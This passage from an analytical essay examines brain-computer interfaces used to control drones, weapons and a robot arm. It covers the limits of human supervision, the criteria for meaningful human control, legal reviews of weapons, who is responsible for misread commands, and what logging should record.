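500 × 5 s = 2,500 s ≈ 42 minutes

He would watch each drone for five seconds and then not look at it again for almost 42 minutes. At 15 metres per second, the drone would fly about 37 km in that time.

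A faster interface would hardly change this. If pressing a button takes half a second of each check, a BCI that took no time would still leave 37.5 minutes of looking and deciding.

The drones could instead contact him only when they needed a decision. If each drone made one request an hour, he would have 42 minutes of work an hour and could just about keep up. With two requests each, he would have 83 minutes of work an hour, and the queue would grow. Requests would also tend to arrive together. If 60 drones found possible targets at the same moment, the last would wait five minutes for an answer, and the army would lose much of the speed it wanted from the swarm. The army could let a drone attack when a time limit runs out, but then nobody would have approved the attack.

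Even a much smaller group may be too large to manage in combat. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark discusses armed drones that would accompany a crewed fighter jet. The US Air Force has considered up to five per jet, and checking five would take 25 seconds at the same rate. According to an analysis he cites, fighter pilots in action may not have time to manage them. People who are short of time also tend to accept a machine's output. Enemark suggests this probably explains some incidents in which operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to override it when it misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies.

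The operator of 500 drones can control when they launch, where they search, how long they fly, what kinds of object they may attack and when they must return. He does not control each drone's choice of target, because he never sees most of those choices. He is like an officer giving orders to troops, but drones, unlike soldiers, cannot understand the purpose of an order or refuse an unlawful one.

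Commanding a swarm as a group also magnifies decoding errors. If NeuroDoctrine's 98% is the share of commands decoded correctly, an operator who commands 500 drones one by one would send about ten of them a wrong command. If he commands them all at once, one command in 50 would misdirect the entire swarm.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Many lawyers and governments want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they disagree about what it requires. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Tracing requires that, for anything the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises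 that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to steer the machine. Our operator's robot arm can plan its own path to the coffee and still meet the tracking condition, as long as it goes there because she wants coffee and stops when she no longer wants it.

Now suppose the arm starts moving in response to brain activity that comes before she has finished deciding. While it is crossing the table, she notices that the coffee is steaming and decides to wait. The arm still satisfies tracking if she can stop it in time, because her new reason changes what it does. A gun that fires on the same early signal fails the condition, because the soldier cannot stop the bullet after noticing something or reconsidering in the next half-second.

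A soldier with an ordinary rifle can change his mind until he reaches a point of no return, whereas a BCI may already have fired by then.

The gun might still satisfy tracing. Someone connected the decoder to the trigger, and someone sent the weapon into the field knowing that it fires before the soldier has decided. If the commander understood this and accepted responsibility, someone can answer for the shot. An army could therefore have a clear chain of responsibility for a weapon that does not respond to the reasons of the person aiming it. Conversely, a decoder may follow its user's wishes very well even though nobody in the chain understands when it will fail, which is a real possibility with large neural networks.

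### A gun that fires on recognition

In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) analyses an early command of this kind. The article appeared in the ICRC's journal, but the argument is Koecke's own. Koecke describes a hypothetical machine gun on a remote-controlled vehicle, which a soldier can fire through an implant in two ways. In Mode A, the soldier searches for a target through the vehicle's camera and then imagines pressing a button. In Mode B, he watches a series of pictures, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds, and the gun fires as soon as his brain responds to a target. According to Koecke, this response comes 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees the picture, before he is consciously aware of the target.

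Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Koecke's review depends on the rules of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Mode A passes because the soldier can hesitate and look again, while Mode B fails because he can neither predict nor veto the shot.

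The roboticist Noel Sharkey gives an example of why a moment's hesitation matters. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near an army platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just killed a wolf that took one of his goats. In Mode A, a soldier has a chance to notice the wolf, but in Mode B the soldier's first reaction could fire the gun.

Koecke argues that testing a soldier's reactions in advance would not justify using Mode B. In such a test, the soldier would respond to thousands of pictures at speed, then judge the same pictures again without time pressure, and he would use the weapon only if the two sets of answers almost always agreed. Koecke objects that the law requires constant care during an operation as well as before it, and that the army has an obvious safer alternative, which is to let the same soldier decide consciously. The article also applies Kwik's three-part model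 of control. Mode B meets the first two parts, because the soldier can understand how it works and choose when to use it, but it fails the third because he cannot supervise and abort an attack.

Koecke also answers the argument that faster warfare makes Mode B necessary by saying that a ban would slow both sides equally. This prediction is doubtful, since an enemy may ignore the ban. But the legal conclusion still holds, because an enemy's violations do not release an army from its duty to protect civilians.

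It also holds if Koecke is wrong about when the soldier becomes aware of the target. A soldier can be fully aware that he is seeing a man with a rifle without having decided to shoot him, just as the drivers' P300 response to a brake light was not a decision to brake.

Koecke underestimates the risk of Mode A, though, by treating the imagined button press as a conscious decision and assuming that the decoder reads it correctly. A soldier who is considering whether to fire may picture himself pressing the button, much as Mehta's chess player pictures a move she may not make. Even at one false activation an hour, less than a tenth of the rate estimated earlier for NeuroCommitSSM, the gun would fire eight times without an order during an eight-hour watch. A weapons review should therefore measure false activations instead of assuming that deliberate control is reliable.

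The early brain response could still be used to turn the camera back to the picture that caught the soldier's attention, while he fired the weapon with a physical trigger. He would find possible targets faster, and a mistaken response would only make him spend a second looking at something that wasn't a target.

### What the Red Cross and governments ask for

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC calls on states to adopt new binding rules that would prohibit weapons whose effects are too unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Enemark mentions proposed limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate and on the kinds of target it may engage. The ICRC also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene in time and switch them off.

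These proposals would apply to a drone launched through a BCI if the drone then selects its own targets, because the operator does not make those choices, whether he launches it by thought or by pressing a button. They would be less relevant to Mode A, where the soldier selects each target and the main danger is a misread command.

US policy requires that operators of supervised autonomous weapons can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The British Ministry of Defence wants "context-appropriate human involvement" and aims to avoid a "responsibility gap" between the machine and its commanders. Enemark adds that a person must have a real opportunity to override the AI before it causes harm, which goes further than requiring a person somewhere in the process. An operator with 500 drones may have a working stop command for each one but still be looking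 at another drone when he needs to use it.

BCIs could make such interventions faster, but Enemark opposes using them to supervise armed drones. He argues that they would weaken the pilot's moral agency and put captured pilots at risk. A prisoner cannot hand over an implant as he would a rifle, and his captors may still see it as part of a weapon. Koecke concludes, somewhat more reassuringly, that the soldier keeps his legal status as a combatant even though he becomes part of a weapon system, which the army therefore has to review as a whole.

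Gielas considers how states could regulate military BCIs without obstructing medical ones. A 1995 protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people, but not other lasers. States could similarly ban implants for military use, or ban BCIs from controlling weapons directly. The second ban would cover both of Koecke's modes and still let a soldier fly an unarmed drone. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a new program could connect the same headset to an armed drone.

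### Who answers for a misread command

On one view, the operator is responsible for what a BCI does, just as she is for any other act, because she chose to use it and knew it could make mistakes. This seems fair if she tells the arm to fetch coffee past a visitor's elbow and it spills the coffee on him. It seems unfair if she asked for water, the decoder read "coffee", and she tried to stop the arm. She would be responsible for an error that someone using their own hand could not have made.

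With a drone, this view also conflicts with criminal law. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. A soldier who never meant to attack lacks that intent, even if he used the system carelessly. Chatham House's *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (2019) suggests examining how interfaces connected to AI would affect courts' assessment of intent and knowledge. That assessment is harder if the interface also writes to the brain, as N3's designers intended. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that the operator might then be unable to tell the machine's input from his own thoughts, so even honest testimony could be misleading.

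Another view is that the maker shares responsibility, having chosen the decoder, set its thresholds and decided how much testing was enough. This works well for the arm, because the maker can measure false activations, improve the design and insure against accidents more easily than the operator can. Under new EU product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A carer who fitted the EEG cap badly might share the blame, as might the operator if she kept using an arm she knew was faulty.

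With a drone, more people can be responsible. The maker may have warned that the decoder was unreliable when the operator was tired, and a commander may have kept him on duty for twelve hours anyway. Sharing responsibility accounts for their decisions better than blaming only the operator. But each of them can also blame the others, and Gielas notes that a neural decoder makes it harder to tell whether a killing resulted from the user's intention, a malfunction or a flaw in the algorithm.

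On the third view, there is a responsibility gap when the operator could not veto the action. Suppose the arm starts on an early signal and knocks over a coffee, scalding a visitor's leg, before the operator can respond. There is no good reason to blame her, because she neither decided on the action nor had a chance to prevent it. Responsibility moves instead to the people who designed an arm that moves too early and too fast for her to stop, and the visitor can seek compensation from the maker that sold it.

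The gap is more serious for the drone because criminal guilt is at stake as well as compensation. Neither the soldier nor the engineers intended the attack, and the commander may have relied on good test results. There may be nobody whom a court can convict of a war crime, even though civilians are dead. The state remains responsible for what its forces did and may owe compensation, so the gap is limited to individual guilt.

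An army can prevent much of this gap in responsibility before the weapon is used. If officials approve a weapon knowing that the operator will have no time to veto its actions, they have made the decision that matters, and they should have to accept responsibility for it in writing. It would be wrong to put a soldier at the controls mainly so that there is someone to blame.

### What the logs have to record

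To apply any of these views, investigators need to know what happened and in what order. Imagine that a drone has destroyed a civilian lorry, and the system has kept this record:

| Time | Event | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The operator's screen shows a military lorry | What he saw |
| 0.90 s | The decoder outputs "attack" with a probability of 0.93 | What the decoder read |
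| 0.95 s | The software accepts the command, since the threshold is 0.90 | Which setting let it through |
| 1.10 s | The drone selects a different lorry | Who chose the target |
| 1.60 s | The decoder recognises "stop" | Whether he tried to cancel |
| 1.75 s | The drone releases its weapon | When the attack became irreversible |
| 1.90 s | The stop command reaches the drone | Whether he could have prevented it |

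The full record shows that the operator never saw the lorry the drone hit. He gave a stop command 150 milliseconds before the weapon's release, but the radio link took 300 milliseconds to deliver it. If the log contained only the accepted command and the release, he would appear to have ordered this attack. With the full record, investigators would ask why the drone was allowed to change targets and who had accepted such a slow link. They would not yet know whether he meant to attack the first lorry.

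The clocks also have to agree. If the drone's clock were 200 milliseconds slow, it would record the release at 1.55 seconds, and the operator would appear to have tried to stop the attack only after it had happened.

The system should also record the decoder version, the last calibration, any changes to the settings and how many other machines needed the operator's attention. It should keep the raw brain signal around each action, because a stop command that the decoder missed leaves no other trace. An implant with 64 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second at two bytes a sample, produces about 14 gigabytes an hour. To limit storage, the system could hold only the last minute, about 230 megabytes, and save it when the machine acts or when someone reports a problem.

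Mantellassi and Madziwa point out that attackers may try to feed false signals into a BCI. People under investigation may also want to change the records. The operator's computer and the drone should therefore keep separate logs, with digital signatures that reveal later changes. An independent body should hold copies, since both the maker and the army have an interest in the outcome of an investigation.

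Brain recordings will not settle what the operator intended. Running the decoder on them again shows only that his signal resembled the one he produced when researchers told him to imagine "attack". Whether he therefore intended to attack is still in dispute. Gielas suggests that continuous monitoring of stress and mental workload could provide some evidence of whether an action was deliberate and informed. It might show that the operator was overloaded, but people under stress also give deliberate orders. A separate physical trigger would provide better evidence that he meant to fire.

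Such monitoring would also give commanders unusually private information, which Gielas warns they could use for surveillance or coercion. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the US Air Force is already studying whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. That project only monitors people, but the same recordings could also be used to control machines.

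UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency when organisations collect neural data, and warns against using the data to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. Consent means little if a soldier's commander can order him to wear the headset, so an army that followed the recommendation would need firm limits on how it uses the recordings. For example, it could keep them out of promotion decisions and open them only to investigate an incident.

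Our operator needs similar protection at home, where a log of her robot arm would also record her brain activity during meals and conversations. She should hold the log and decide who sees it, unless the arm has injured someone and a court needs the few minutes around the accident.
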